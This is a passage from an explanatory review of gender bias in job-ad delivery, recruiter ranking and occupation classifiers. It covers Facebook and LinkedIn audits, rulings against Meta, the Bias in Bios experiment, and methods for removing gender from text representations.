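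The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021, with the goal of attracting applicants. LinkedIn tells advertisers which counties an advertisement's viewers are in, but not their gender. Imana and colleagues therefore took names from North Carolina's voter records and uploaded only men's names from half of the counties and only women's from the other half, so that a view from the first half had to come from a man. They compared women's share of the two audiences with the same *z* test that the pymetrics study used for selection rates.

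On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant difference in the same direction as the gender difference in the existing workforce. The Instacart, Netflix and Reeds advertisements each reached a higher proportion of women than the advertisement they were paired with. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference. The ninth, for sales jobs, was only just significant, and the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the difference.

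The evidence that LinkedIn treated men and women equally is weaker than the evidence that Facebook did not. In one LinkedIn run, women were 54% of the identifiable viewers for Instacart and 49% for Domino's. The gap could be due to chance (*z* = 1.6, with about 900 such views in total) or to a modest real skew. LinkedIn also hid the location of 31% to 43% of views in the runs for which the paper gives a breakdown.

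Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook test, this time setting the ads to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a significant difference. An employer can therefore reduce the skew by setting its ads to seek views instead of applicants, though it may pay to reach many people who have no interest in the job.

People with similar qualifications may not be equally interested in a job. Women may click more often on an Instacart advertisement because they know the company or prefer its working hours, in which case Facebook's predictions would be correct. Imana and colleagues argue that this is no defence, because US law makes an exception for qualifications but not for a platform's interest in clicks. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far employment law applies to advertising platforms. Their test shows that Facebook's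 audiences skew the same way as the workforce, but not whether they skew further, which is what amplification would mean here.

### From views to hires

An outside auditor sees the data a platform reports to its advertisers, mainly views and clicks. These data can show that women had less chance to learn about a job, but not who applied, who was qualified or whom the employer hired.

Women's share of an ad's clicks can differ from their share of its views. In the STEM campaign, women received 44% of the views but made 3,507 of the 7,077 clicks, or almost half, because they clicked at a higher rate than men. If men and women had received equal numbers of views and clicked at the same rates as before, women would have made about 56% of the clicks. The skewed delivery thus reduced the number of women who visited the website, but its visitors were still almost evenly divided between men and women.

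An advertisement for a particular vacancy could have a quite different result. Some people who click never apply, and women may decide differently from men about whether to apply. People also hear about jobs from friends or find them on other sites, so someone who misses an advertisement may still learn of the job. To measure the effect on hiring, a researcher would need to combine the platform's records of who was shown the advertisement with the employer's records of applicants.

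### Complaints against Facebook

Some earlier complaints accused employers of deliberately excluding women. ACLU's *Facebook EEOC Complaints* describes charges against Facebook and ten other employers over job advertisements targeted only at men. Ali and colleagues report that, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target job, housing and credit advertisements by gender, age or ZIP code. Imana and colleagues ran their audit after that change and still found a skew.

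In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking (2022) filed a charge with the EEOC against Facebook's parent company, Meta. The group asked the agency to investigate "systemic gender and age discrimination" in job advertising on Facebook.

European groups have also tested job advertisements. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes a test on Facebook and Google that, according to Imana and colleagues, reproduced the earlier Facebook findings with European users. In later tests by the campaign group Global Witness, men made up 91% of the audience for its advertisements for mechanic jobs, according to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*.

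Global Witness then worked with women's rights groups on complaints to national equality bodies. In the Netherlands, the Clara Wichmann Foundation asked for a ruling. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). The institute concluded that Facebook mainly showed ads for "typically female professions" to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

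France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. The complaint, from Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, relied on Global Witness's 2023 findings. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that the Defender gave Meta three months to make the display of job advertisements non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

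Both bodies called the discrimination indirect, so neither had to find that Meta intended to keep women from seeing certain jobs. This matches the experimental evidence, in which trying to get more clicks for less money produces a gender skew.

### LinkedIn's rule for recruiter searches

When a recruiter searches for candidates, LinkedIn finds every member who meets the search criteria, then a machine-learning model ranks them by the likelihood of a successful hire. In 2018 the company tested an extra step that reorders the list so that each gender's share of the top results stays close to its share of everyone who met the criteria. LinkedIn employees Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) explain the method in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*.

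Suppose 30% of the people who meet the criteria are women. For the first *k* places on the list, the rule aims to keep the number of women between these limits:

⌊0.3 × *k*⌋ ≤ women in the first *k* places ≤ ⌈0.3 × *k*⌉

The brackets on the left round down and those on the right round up. Men have the same limits with 0.7 in place of 0.3. The software fills the list from the top, and at each place it does the following:

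1. It checks whether either gender would fall below its minimum. If so, it adds that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
2. If neither would, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that is still below its maximum.

If every man scores higher than every woman, men take the first three places. At the fourth, the minimum number of women is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which rounds down to 1, so the highest-scoring woman goes there. Other women follow at places 7 and 10, so the top ten includes three women, compared with none in the original ranking.

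The rule also works against women when they score best. If every woman scored higher than every man, women would still take only places 1, 4 and 7, and men would take the other seven. A list with this rule closely reflects the gender mix of the people who met the search criteria, whichever gender the model scores higher. If fewer women list the job title or skill that a recruiter types in, the rule preserves that shortage.

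Geyik and colleagues chose this rule over three alternatives partly because it was simple and kept more of the highest-scoring candidates near the top. They prove that it can always meet the minimum requirements with up to three groups. With four or more groups, such as combinations of gender and age, two groups can end up needing the same place in the ranking.

LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom, chosen at random, got the new ranking.

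| Measure | Original ranking | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew against the less-represented gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages recruiters sent | – | No significant change |
| Messages candidates accepted | – | No significant change |

A search counts as representative only if both genders meet their minimum at every place on the list. Even a random order would often fail this test. With 30% women, a random list has no woman in its first four places 24% of the time. Lists with too few men also fail. The first row therefore doesn't show that two thirds of the original searches were biased against women.

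The second row is better evidence of how large the imbalance was. Skew is the logarithm of a gender's share of the top results divided by its share of the people who met the criteria:

skew = ln(share of the top *k* results / share of people meeting the criteria)

A score of −0.259 means the less-represented gender in a typical search had about 77% of its expected share of the top 100, and −0.011 means about 99%. The paper's worked example appears to use base-10 logarithms, although its formula uses natural logarithms. If the test also used base-10, the starting figure would be 55% instead of 77%. Either way, the rule removed nearly all the imbalance. The average score doesn't show how often women were the less-represented gender.

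Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many, so the new order did not make the tool noticeably less useful to recruiters. LinkedIn then extended the rule to all users of its recruiter product. The message totals do not show whether more women heard from recruiters or got jobs, and a recruiter who sees more women can still write to the same number of them.

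### Which jobs a job board suggests

Job boards may suggest different jobs to men and women with the same experience. Zhang and Kuhn (2024) tested this on Chinese job boards with matched male and female profiles. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) reports that Zhang and Kuhn found gender bias in the recommendations and traced systematic gaps to content-based algorithms that use gender as an input.

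A content-based algorithm recommends jobs by comparing the details in a person's profile with those in each vacancy. Other methods rely on behaviour, for instance by suggesting jobs that similar users have opened. If the profile includes gender, a content-based algorithm can treat it like a skill and match the person to jobs that usually go to that gender. A job board could fix this fault by withholding the gender field from the algorithm. Real profiles would still contain proxies for gender, which matched profiles keep the same for both genders.

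Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi asked six small open language models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", for each of 332,044 jobs advertised on an Indian government portal. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time and Gemma 87.3%. The most balanced model, Llama-3.1, chose her 41% of the time.

The researchers then adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for half the jobs overall, and measured how unevenly it distributed women and men across occupations. Their measure, the dissimilarity index, is the share of either gender that would have to change occupation for the two distributions to match. It ranged from 21% to 38%, while a model that ignored gender would score close to zero. Most of the models also chose women for jobs with lower advertised pay than men. The pay gap was about 9% for Llama-3.1 and 57% for Ministral, but an earlier version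 of Llama chose women for better-paid jobs.

This test is more likely to show gender bias than ordinary use on most job boards, because the models were given only the candidates' gender and had to choose one candidate. Gender might matter much less if the models could compare real work histories. But about 2% of the advertisements stated a preference for men or women, and the models usually followed it, even though many countries prohibit employers from stating one.

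## The Bias in Bios experiment

Software that suggests vacancies or finds candidates for a recruiter often has to work out a person's occupation. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether text classifiers do this equally well for women and men. The team included Geyik and Kenthapadi, who developed LinkedIn's ranking rule. The experiment began a line of research that continues on the same biographies. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026), for example, used them to compare 16 open language models.

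Some networking sites store each member's job title in a separate field. Elsewhere, recruiters may have to read candidates' own websites to find out their occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected machine learning to replace some of that reading.

### The biographies

The researchers took the biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen snapshots from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with a name and a job title, as in their invented example "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 most common occupations, merged some titles ("economics professor" became "professor") and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 biographies in English, with a median length of 72 words and punctuation marks.

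Most people write such biographies about themselves in the third person, so the pronouns usually show how they describe their own gender. The code Microsoft published for rebuilding the dataset uses the pronouns to assign each person one of two genders. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out people who are neither men nor women, and that someone else may have written some of the biographies.

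The groups in the dataset differ greatly in size, with 118,400 professors but only 1,406 rappers. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) reports 11,301 men and 1,972 women among the surgeons, and 136 women among the rappers. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the training data, women's share ranges from 9.7% of rappers to 92.9% of dietitians.

Each classifier predicted which of the 28 occupations a person had from a biography without its first sentence, which stated the occupation. For Nancy Lee, a nurse, the remaining text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained the classifiers on 65% of the biographies, used 10% for checks during development and kept 25%, or 99,335, for the final test.

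### Three ways to read a biography

The simplest classifier uses a "bag of words", a record of which words appear in a text but not their order. Training gives every word a weight for every occupation. To classify a new biography, the software adds up the weights of its words for each occupation and picks the occupation with the highest total. The word "diabetes" might raise the total for nurse and lower the total for architect.

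The second classifier replaces each word in a biography with its embedding, a list of numbers, and calculates the scores from the average of these embeddings. It can therefore make some use of a word that was rare in the training biographies if the word's embedding resembles those of more common words.

The third is a neural network that processes the embeddings in order, forwards and backwards, and combines the results using attention weights. These weights set how much each word counts towards the prediction and add up to 1 across the biography.

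The researchers trained each classifier twice, once on the full text after the first sentence and once on the same text with the person's first name and these words deleted: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms".

### The gender gap in true positive rate

The true positive rate for female surgeons is the share of them whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. For any occupation *y*, the gender gap in true positive rate is the women's rate minus the men's:

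gap(*y*) = P(label is *y* | woman, occupation is *y*) − P(label is *y* | man, occupation is *y*)

The vertical bar means "given". A negative gap means the classifier misses a larger share of the women than of the men. Because the measure compares women and men who already have the same occupation, a shortage of female surgeons does not by itself create a gap.

With names and pronouns in the text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. The test data are a quarter of the total, so they should contain roughly 480 female and 2,830 male surgeons. For those numbers, the *z* test for selection rates gives about −7, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

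Surgeons are one example of a wider pattern. The table shows the correlation between the gap and women's share of an occupation across the 28 occupations.

| Classifier | With names and pronouns | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

All the classifiers tended to miss women more often than men in mostly male occupations, and the reverse was true in mostly female ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that these gaps shrank when they deleted names and pronouns, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Some occupations still had very large gaps.

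Newer models have produced similar results. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa on the same biographies and found a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was still 0.75 when they tested the classifier on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1, an older open language model, on a reduced version of the dataset. Llama identified the occupation of 76% of the women and 69% of the men, but the typical gap within an occupation was 28.5 percentage points. That figure is a root mean square (the square root of the average squared gap), so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Some of it may be noise, since even the full dataset has very few women or men in some occupations.

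### Why the gap follows women's share

A classifier can produce this pattern just by maximizing its accuracy. Han and colleagues count 7,521 male surgeons and 13,492 male physicians in the training data, or 1.8 physicians for every surgeon. Among women, they count 1,308 surgeons and 13,156 physicians, or 10 physicians for every surgeon.

A biography that mentions a medical degree and a hospital could describe either a surgeon or a physician. If the subject is a man, "surgeon" is the better guess when the rest of the text is more than 1.8 times as likely to come from a surgeon as from a physician. For a woman, that ratio must exceed 10. At a ratio of five, a male surgeon would therefore be labelled correctly, but a female surgeon with the same biography would be labelled a physician.

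The trained classifiers only approximate this calculation, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that their neural network used gender to separate similar occupations with different gender mixes, such as physicians and surgeons. Using gender this way can raise overall accuracy, but it leads to more mistakes for female surgeons and for men in female-dominated occupations.

### The compounding theorem

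De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a classifier compounds an imbalance if it correctly recognises a smaller proportion of an occupation's minority gender than of its majority gender. They prove that when women are the minority, this makes their share of the people correctly recognised lower than their share of the occupation.

To prove it, call women's share of the occupation *w*, and the true positive rates for women and men *t*₁ and *t*₂.

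1. Among *N* people in the occupation, *wN* are women and (1 − *w*)*N* are men.
2. The classifier recognises *t*₁*wN* of the women and *t*₂(1 − *w*)*N* of the men.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the number of women per man among those recognised: [*w* / (1 − *w*)] × [*t*₁ / *t*₂].
4. The first bracket is the number of women per man in the whole occupation. The second is below 1 because *t*₁ is smaller than *t*₂. There are therefore fewer women per man among those recognised, so women's share is lower too.

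The proof does not use the condition that women are less than half of the occupation. The group with the lower true positive rate loses share whatever its size, and the condition only restricts the theorem to cases where the smaller group's share shrinks. Swapping women and men in the theorem gives the same result for male nurses.

In the test data, women were 14.6% of surgeons, or 1,460 out of every 10,000. At the rates above, the bag-of-words classifier would recognise 796 of these women and 6,063 of the 8,540 men, so women would be 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. The classifier therefore amplifies the skew relative to the data.

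The theorem doesn't cover people whom the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons. A recruiter searching for surgeons would see them too, and their gender mix could be different. Suppose the classifier labelled 1,500 physicians as surgeons, 450 of them women. Women would then make up 14.9% of the recruiter's list, slightly more than their share of actual surgeons. But the list would still include only 796 of the 1,460 women who were surgeons.

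Orgad and Belinkov's results suggest that wrong labels offset some of the skew. They measured precision, the share of people given an occupation's label who actually have that occupation. In the original test data, the gender gap in precision correlated with women's share of the occupation (0.71). So in male-dominated occupations, wrong labels tended to be more common among the women given the label than among the men.

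When Orgad and Belinkov balanced the test data by gender, the correlation for precision became strongly negative, at −0.80 or −0.89 depending on the method. A likely reason is that the original data contain few female surgeons and many female physicians who can be mislabeled as surgeons. The same model can therefore give opposite results for precision depending on the gender balance of the test data, while the result for the true positive rate hardly changes.

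De-Arteaga and colleagues also make a moral argument, drawing on the idea from political philosophy that people have a general duty not to harm others through actions that build on, and add to, an earlier injustice. On this view, it is wrong to use software that misses female surgeons if past discrimination is why there are so few of them. The classifiers can't show whether it is. The researchers add that repeated use would make the imbalance worse, which they illustrate with a ten-round simulation.

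### Swapping the gendered words

A gap in recognition could come from the pronouns themselves or from other differences between women's and men's biographies. To separate the two, the researchers removed first names from the test biographies and replaced each gendered word with its counterpart, so that "she" became "he", but changed nothing else.

The swap changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% with averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. A classifier that ignored gender would have made the same predictions after the swap. These percentages include every change, even from one wrong occupation to another, and some of the changes may have come from removing the first name.

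The swap shows what a classifier would predict for the same biography with the other gender's words. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that it doesn't show what would have happened if the person had been of the other gender, because they might then have had a different career and written a different biography.

The swap most often corrected confusions between related occupations with different gender mixes. The table gives the results for the bag-of-words classifier.

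| Person | Prediction with original words | Correct prediction after the swap | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Model | Rapper | 14.7 |
| Woman | Teacher | Pastor | 8.5 |
| Woman | Professor | Software engineer | 6.5 |
| Woman | Professor | Surgeon | 4.8 |
| Woman | Physician | Surgeon | 3.8 |
| Man | Attorney | Paralegal | 7.1 |
| Man | Architect | Interior designer | 4.7 |
| Man | Professor | Dietitian | 4.3 |
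| Man | Photographer | Interior designer | 3.5 |
| Man | Teacher | Yoga teacher | 3.3 |

These figures can't be percentages of the people whom the classifier labelled correctly only after the swap, as the paper describes them. If they were, the percentages for male paralegals would have to add up to 100 across all 27 possible wrong answers. "Attorney" accounts for 7.1, and none of the other 26 can be above 3.3, or it would have made the list, so the total is at most 93.

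The figures make more sense as percentages of all the women or men in an occupation. A quarter of the dataset's 136 female rappers is 34, and five of 34 is 14.7%. On this reading, several rows must be based on a handful of people, and the 3.3% for male yoga teachers probably represents two men.

The two rows for surgeons involve more people and are more informative. If the percentages refer to all female surgeons, the classifier mislabelled 8.6% of them as professors or physicians but labelled them correctly once their biographies used male words. That is about half of the 16.5-point gap, so the gendered words alone probably explain much of it.

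### Why deleting names and pronouns is not enough

De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deleting names and pronouns to the curtain that some orchestras use at auditions. The curtain hides the player, but the sound of their shoes can still reveal their gender, so orchestras also put down a carpet or ask players to take their shoes off.

If a classifier's true positive rates for women and men still differ after names and pronouns are deleted from the biographies, the gap must come from other differences in the text. If women's and men's biographies in each occupation differed only in those words, deleting them would leave the classifier no way to treat the two groups differently, and the rates would be equal.

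To test whether the edited biographies of men and women still differed, the researchers trained new classifiers to predict gender from them. They used 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, so a classifier could not succeed by learning that most nurses are women. Guessing would be right half the time. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%.

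Only 15 occupations have at least 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the training data, according to Han and colleagues' counts, so the paper may describe this sample inaccurately. The results still show that the edited text reveals gender fairly often, but far from always. Deleting every word associated with gender would not be feasible, because so many words have some association with it.

The researchers also looked for words that acted as proxies for gender. The network that predicted gender gave the most total attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The researchers then compared how much attention the two versions of the occupation network gave these words. The version trained without names and pronouns gave more weight to "women" in every occupation. The other words showed a similar change, though it was smaller for "husband".

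That version also gave a lot of weight to "she" when the researchers tested it on unedited biographies, even though the word had never appeared in its training biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, which let the network apply what it had learned from similar words.

Attention weights are weaker evidence than they may appear. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights often disagree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights can lead to the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) was less critical and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to which words matter.

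The word "women" can also help the network predict an occupation for reasons other than the subject's gender. For example, a physician of either gender might mention women's health. The network gave the word some weight even in occupations with little or no gap, so using information about gender doesn't always lead to unequal recognition.

De-Arteaga and colleagues regard the deletion as a partial success because it reduced the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, treats such word lists as a weak starting point. Researchers have since used the biographies to test many stronger methods.

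### From biographies to hiring

Everyone in the dataset already has the occupation that the classifier is meant to identify, and the test doesn't measure how good they are at it. The survey therefore places the dataset at the sourcing stage of hiring, when employers look for possible candidates. Other datasets in the survey record whether an employer called an applicant back or made an offer.

This limits what the experiment can show about shortlists, but it makes the labels more reliable. A record of past offers may contain the recruiters' bias, whereas a biography is fairly reliable evidence of whether someone is a surgeon. Nobody can explain the gap by claiming that the women the classifier missed weren't really surgeons.

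A more serious problem is that the researchers hid the sentence with the job title. A real résumé normally states the title, and pronouns add little information once software can read the word "surgeon". De-Arteaga and colleagues call identifying someone's current occupation the simplest task recruiting software has to perform, and point out that the information is not always available in a convenient form. That is a good reason to study the task, but the gaps are probably smaller wherever software can read the title. The experiment is more relevant to people who have not held the job they are seeking, such as graduates and people changing careers, although it did not test them.

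The classifiers also had to choose a single occupation for each biography. Recruiting software usually ranks people instead, so a woman whose biography scores slightly higher for physician than for surgeon could still appear in a search for surgeons. Her rank in that search would then matter more than her label. Later experiments have shown people the suggestions of similar classifiers and measured whom they choose, which is closer to how recruiters use software.

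The biographies are not a representative sample of workers. In LabHC's online copy of the dataset, *Bias in Bios*, almost 30% of the subjects are professors. The table compares women's share of five occupations in Han and colleagues' counts with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the US workforce in 2025.

| Occupation in the biographies | Women in the training biographies (%) | Women in the US workforce, 2025 (%) |
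|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90.8 | 87.3 |
| Attorney | 38.3 | 42.9 |
| Accountant | 36.7 | 59.1 |
| Software engineer | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| Surgeon | 14.8 | 25.9 |

The biographies are older than the official figures and not only American, and the job categories don't match exactly (for example, the official figure for accountants includes auditors). Accountants still stand out because most of them in America are women, but a classifier trained on these biographies would learn that most are men. Software can therefore pick up a skew that comes from who has a biography online rather than from who does the job.

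De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the people in their dataset differ from the workforce, but think this difference is unlikely to undermine their findings. Their view is reasonable for the general pattern, which appeared with three kinds of classifier and again in Orgad and Belinkov's test. It is less convincing for the size of the gap in any one occupation, which could change with a different sample.

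Women and men with the same job title may do different work. In 2022, women were 24% of general surgeons in the US, 11% of urologists and 6% of orthopaedic surgeons, according to *Women are changing the face of medicine in America*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). In 2025, women were 7.0% of orthopaedic surgeons and 65.1% of doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology, according to the AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026).

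Such differences could create a gap even if the classifier did not use gender. Suppose it recognised 80% of orthopaedic surgeons and 50% of other surgeons, regardless of gender. If 60% of the male surgeons but only 20% of the female surgeons worked in orthopaedics, it would recognise 68% of the men and 56% of the women.

De-Arteaga and colleagues accept this possibility. They suggest that the remaining differences between the biographies may reflect either how women and men describe themselves or what they specialise in, and their data don't separate the two. Specialisation can't explain the predictions that changed when the researchers changed "she" to "he", because the swap didn't alter anyone's specialty. But it could explain some of the gap that remained after they deleted names and pronouns. Deleting more gendered words would not remove that part of the gap, because the classifier would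 be responding to words such as "orthopaedic".

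## Taking gender out of the text or the model

Deleting names and pronouns from the biographies narrowed the gap but left much of it, because other words still revealed gender. From 2019, researchers using the same biographies tried to remove gender from the numbers that software calculates from the text. They also disagreed about whether the gap comes from the general text that language models learn from, in which case removing the bias from a model once could help every employer that uses it, or from the occupational data, in which case each developer has to deal with it separately.

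### Debiased embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed the first remedy in 2016, when they found the gender direction in word embeddings. Their method separates words that have a gender by definition, such as "she" and "father", from neutral words, such as "nurse". It removes the gender direction from the neutral words, then adjusts pairs like "he" and "she" so that they differ only in gender.

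*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) tested whether this makes a classifier fairer. The study used the same kind of neural network as the original experiment and gave it four kinds of input. The gap in the table is the average size of the gender gap in true positive rate, ignoring its direction. The last column shows how often a second classifier correctly predicted a person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography. Always guessing "man" would be right about 54% of the time.

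| Input | Accuracy (%) | Average gap (percentage points) | Gender guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 81.8 | 9.1 | 86 |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4 | 7.0 | 68 |
| Debiased embeddings | 80.7 | 11.9 | 88 |
| Strongly debiased embeddings | 81.7 | 6.9 | 66 |

The standard debiasing method made the gap almost a third wider. Prost and colleagues explain this by how far each word leans towards the male or female end of the gender direction. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, but in ordinary embeddings their small leanings add up to noise that hides the few clearly gendered words. Debiasing removes the leanings of the neutral words and keeps those of words like "he" and "she", so the network can detect gender more easily.

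Strong debiasing treats every word as neutral and gives "he" and "she" identical numbers. It narrowed the gap as much as deleting the words did, but lowered accuracy by 0.1 points instead of 1.4. Most of the reduction in the gap came from making such pairs identical. When the researchers only removed the gender direction, the gap was 10.3 points, wider than with no debiasing. Even with strong debiasing, the second classifier guessed gender correctly for two thirds of people, so proxies for gender remained.

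### Nullspace projection

Strong debiasing removes a single direction, which researchers choose from a list of word pairs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let the data show which directions carry gender, and found that there were dozens to hundreds of them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works on the list of numbers that represents a whole biography:

1. Train a linear classifier to guess gender. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights *w* form a direction in space.
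2. Remove the part of every biography that lies along this direction.
3. Train a new gender classifier on what is left, and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier can do better than guessing, or for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Retrain the last layer of the occupation classifier on the cleaned numbers.

For a biography *x*, the second step is

*x*′ = *x* − [(*w* · *x*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

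Suppose a biography is (2, 3) and the gender classifier's weights are (1, 1). Then *w* · *x* is 5 and *w* · *w* is 2, so the method subtracts 2.5 from each number and leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The classifier's score, which is the sum of these two numbers, is now 0. Every other biography also scores 0 after the same step, so the classifier can no longer distinguish women from men. The nullspace is the set of all points that score 0.

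A dataset can pass this test as a whole even if gender is still easy to guess within one occupation, such as nursing. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. They left names and pronouns in the text. The gaps in the table are root mean squares, and the correlation is between the gap and women's share of an occupation. FastText is a set of word embeddings, and BERT is an early language model.

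| Representation | Rounds | Accuracy before and after (%) | Gap before and after (points) | Correlation before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100 | 78.2, 80.1 | 20.3, 12.4 | 0.89, 0.67 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1, 73.0 | 18.4, 8.9 | 0.90, 0.43 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9, 75.2 | 18.4, 9.5 | 0.88, 0.47 |

With FastText and BERT, the method halved the gap but lowered accuracy by five or six points. It could not be expected to close the gap completely, because hiding gender from a classifier doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates. The rates may still differ if, for instance, female and male surgeons tend to have different specialties.

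### What linear methods leave behind

Nullspace projection guarantees only that no weighted sum of the numbers representing a biography can be used to predict gender. Suppose each biography were represented by two numbers, either 1 or −1, with the same sign for every woman and opposite signs for every man. No straight line would separate the two groups, but software could still identify everyone's gender by multiplying the two numbers, which would give 1 for women and −1 for men.

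Ravfogel and colleagues found such traces when they applied the method to words instead of biographies. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning words from female-leaning ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Another non-linear classifier did no better than chance. An occupation classifier can't use the traces if it applies only a linear step to the cleaned numbers, but an employer that feeds the same numbers into a larger network loses this protection.

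*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender in word embeddings from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection, and disturbed other relationships between words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced the linear gender classifier with a neural network, which can find curved boundaries as well as straight ones.

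Removing non-linear traces of gender can also remove information about occupation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier correctly guessed gender 56.8% of the time and occupation 68.5% of the time when the method kept 200 dimensions of each biography's representation. With only 50 dimensions, accuracy on gender fell to 54.0%, about the level of always guessing "man", but accuracy on occupation fell to 54.2%.

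A newer method removes gender with less loss of accuracy in predicting occupation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that, with a DeepSeek model, the method had 76% accuracy in predicting occupation and about 57% in predicting gender. At the same gender accuracy, a competing method had between 50% and 70% accuracy on occupation. With a Llama model, the new method's occupation accuracy was about 81%, but its gender accuracy was also higher, at 63%.

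These figures describe the dataset as a whole, while the gap in true positive rate compares women and men within one occupation. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tested for gender information within each class after linear erasure. On the biographies, most methods passed the overall test but left a lot of gender information within classes. A classifier could use that information to treat female surgeons differently from male ones.

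### Pretraining or occupational data

A language model is first trained on general text, a stage called pretraining. A developer can then train it further for a particular task, such as recognising occupations. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used the language model RoBERTa and biographies without pronouns to test which stage produces the gap.

They first measured the pretrained model's stereotypes by comparing the probabilities it gave to sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse". They then removed gender from its embeddings to varying degrees, trained each version on the biographies and compared women's and men's true positive rates. Removing gender reduced the stereotypes but barely changed the gaps in true positive rates after training. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the surgeon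 was a man.

A model with no pretraining had a similar pattern of gaps across occupations (the correlation with the ordinary model was 0.93), although its accuracy was 80.4% instead of 86.3%. Steed and colleagues estimated that the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's was 6.5% higher where women's share of the training biographies was 10% higher. They estimated that removing as much stereotype as the cleaning had removed for nurses changed the ratio by only 0.5%.

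This suggests balancing the training data, with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. When Steed and colleagues tried this, the pattern of gaps hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94 before and after. The correlation alone doesn't show that the gaps stayed the same size, because halving all of them would leave the pattern the same, but they also describe the gaps themselves as relatively stable.

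Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, got a different result with the same language model. They balanced the training data by either repeating biographies of the minority gender or discarding some of the majority's. The table gives the correlation between the gap and women's share of an occupation, and a score that is higher when a second classifier can more easily extract gender from the model's internal numbers.

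| Training biographies | Ease of extracting gender | Correlation | Correlation after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding biographies to balance the training data more than halved the correlation. The researchers then retrained only the language model's last layer, which picks the occupation, on the original unbalanced data, and most of the correlation came back. Training on balanced data had made the last layer use gender less, but the rest of the model still contained gender information. Deleting gendered words removed the most gender information but hardly changed the correlation.

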